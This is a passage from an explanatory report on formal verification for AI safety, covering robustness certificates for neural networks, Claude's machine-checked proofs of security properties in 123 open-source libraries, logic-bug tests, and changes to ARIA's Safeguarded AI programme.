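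The developer has to estimate *p* by sampling. If 300 noisy copies all give the same answer, then by the 3/*n* rule, *p* is at least 0.99 with 95 percent confidence, which gives the radius of 1.16. Doubling the radius with the same amount of noise would take about 1.8 million copies that all agree. More noise also increases the radius, but it makes the image harder to recognise. The guarantee applies to the majority answer, not to the network's answer on a single copy. The developer has to repeat the sampling for each new input.

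### Why a small change is not a paraphrase

Most of these proofs cover a *ball* or a box, meaning all inputs numerically close to a given one. Numerical closeness is a poor match for what people consider a small change. If colour values run from 0 to 1, a certificate with a radius of 1.16 covers a faint tint that shifts all 3,072 values of a small image by 0.02, which is a change of length 1.11. It does not cover turning a single black pixel white, because that change has length √3, or about 1.73.

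*Science of Safe AI* makes the same criticism of research on image classifiers, where the changes that matter in practice come from rain, fog and objects people add to a scene. The printed walls that stopped self-driving systems in simulation were a change of this kind. The new scene may differ greatly from every earlier one at each pixel, so no ball of reasonable size around the earlier scenes would include it.

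Researchers can describe more realistic changes by attaching a second network that generates them. One benchmark in the competition uses a generator that slants handwritten digits, and the tool has to prove that the classifier correctly classifies every digit the generator can produce within a stated range. The generator serves as the world model, so the proof doesn't cover distortions it can't produce. Realistic changes are also hard to verify over a useful range. A benchmark for indoor robots covers camera movements of only about a hundredth of a millimetre.

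Text adds another difficulty, because nobody can change a sentence by 0.02. "I posted the coat back on Monday" and "The parcel went off at the start of the week" share hardly any words. The text benchmark deals with this in four steps:

1. The researchers collect sentences of one type, such as questions about whether the user is talking to a robot.
2. They generate variants of each sentence by changing letters, replacing words and having a language model rephrase it.
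3. A language model turns every variant into a list of 30 numbers, and the researchers draw the smallest box that contains all these lists.
4. A verification tool tries to prove that a small classifier gives the right label to every point in the box.

Such a proof could support a chatbot that has to say it is a machine whenever somebody asks. But a paraphrase that nobody generated may fall outside the box. The box may also contain a sentence with a different meaning, in which case the proof guarantees that the classifier will mislabel it. The proof covers only the classifier, not the language model that produces the 30 numbers. If an update to that model changed the numbers, the researchers would have to draw new boxes and redo the proofs.

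### Claude's proofs about 123 libraries

Engineers have proved properties of ordinary programs much larger than the text classifier, but the proofs took a lot of work. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), the proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines. CompCert, a verified compiler, took about three person-years and 42,000 lines. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, notes that systems built on verified components such as seL4, including a crewed helicopter, withstood sustained attacks by red teams.

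In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a program-verification company, reported a much larger effort. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) describes how they used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. At seL4's rate of 10,000 lines per person-year, the 180 million lines of proof would have taken 18,000 person-years. This comparison probably overstates how much Claude accomplished, because machine-written proofs about individual processor instructions tend to be long.

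The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for *fuzzing* open-source software, or running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether it crashes. According to РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Ukrainian news report on the study, Claude turned the existing fuzz tests into precise specifications, then wrote proofs that 239 entry points in the libraries would not cause failures under stated conditions. Because Rocq, an independent proof checker, checked the proofs, users don't have to trust Claude's reasoning, as Tegmark and Omohundro proposed for programs written by an untrusted AI. They still have to trust that the specifications describe the right property.

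Anthropic says the work uncovered hundreds of hidden bugs, including:

- a counter that could drop below zero and make a decompression program write outside its allotted memory;
- a fault in an image decoder that appears only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory;
- a read outside the permitted memory that depends on the order of operations on files;
- a vulnerability in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

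Proofs can find faults that fuzzing misses, such as the one in the image decoder, which a fuzzer that tries mostly small files would never trigger. Claude also repaired bugs and wrote new proofs for the corrected code.

Claude's proofs apply to the compiled program, the instructions that a processor carries out, so nobody has to trust the compiler. Cedar's proofs, by contrast, cover a model of the program that AWS ships. Claude's proofs are limited to instructions for RISC-V processors, though, and most servers and phones use other types. Compiling the same library for those processors produces different instructions, which the proofs don't automatically cover.

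Anthropic acknowledges further limits, according to РБК-Украина. Each guarantee covers only the properties, inputs and assumptions in its proof. The programs must do one thing at a time and include all the code they need, and they run in a model of Linux rather than Linux itself. The main property is also modest, since a decompression program that never crashes could still produce the wrong output for every file.

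### Bugs outside the proof

A bug can also lie in code that the proof doesn't cover. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes fuzzing a verified version of zlib, a compression library, with help from Claude. In 105 million runs, the verified code had no memory errors. The paper also reports two bugs outside that code, an overflow in the runtime (the software that Lean programs need to run) and a crash in an unverified file parser. This is strong evidence that the proofs worked where they applied, and a reason to extend proofs to the whole compiled program.

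A second Anthropic study suggests that stating the right property may now be harder than finding where a program violates it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes tests on 21 known *logic bugs*, which make a program break a rule it should follow but don't necessarily crash it. Claude Mythos 5 looked for them by attempting informal proofs of correctness, which no checker verified. It found 8 of the 21 when it had to work out the rule from the code, and all 21 when the researchers told it the rule. When it reviewed the code without attempting a proof, it found 11 without being told the rule and 20 with it.

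Claude may have remembered some of the bugs. When researchers asked about them without showing any code, Claude Opus 5 and later models recalled at least eight of the ten bugs disclosed up to 2024. But memory is unlikely to explain the increase from 8 to 21, because the model had the same training in both conditions.

The researchers also found new bugs, including one in Linux's eBPF verifier, which is itself a tool for proving code safe. A sound proof method therefore protects users only if its implementation is also correct.

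Both studies concern the software around AI models, not the models themselves. The shop could use such methods to prove that its refund gateway's machine code enforces the $500 cap, but not that its judge model gives the right verdicts.

### What became of Safeguarded AI

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, which began with Dalrymple's plan for guaranteed safe AI, has also moved towards verifying software. The original programme had three parts, which would build languages and tools for writing world models and checking proofs, train AI systems to use them, and run a safeguarded AI in a real setting such as a power grid. ARIA hoped that success would persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

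ARIA dropped the second part in late 2025, while it was still choosing whom to fund. In an interview about the decision (ARIA, 2025), the programme's leadership describes widening the first part from control systems to software and hardware in general. Ammann, who now directs the programme, explained the change in a new plan in May 2026. General AI models had improved faster than ARIA expected, so it moved the £18 million from training AI systems to tools. Ammann also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before, and now wants to use AI to build secure systems that make society more resilient.

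The third part has also changed, and now starts with cybersecurity. It may extend to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve. Neural networks remain in scope. The tools should be able to represent a network that controls a physical system, along with a learned certificate that a simple checker can confirm.

So far, ARIA has produced more theory than working safeguards. In September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* gave the programme's budget as £59 million and listed many projects on the mathematics of world models and specifications. One active project at Oxford aimed to certify AI agents. Another, on faster calculations for verifying neural networks, was listed as closed, though it may simply have finished. Ammann's plan describes the main toolkit as still to be delivered and reports no AI system running under a quantitative guarantee.

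Ammann expects that as AI agents write more of the proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to check. ARIA is therefore paying for tools that show reviewers edge cases and hidden assumptions. The programme is due to end in late 2027, and Ammann expects its most important applications to come afterwards, from other people using its tools.
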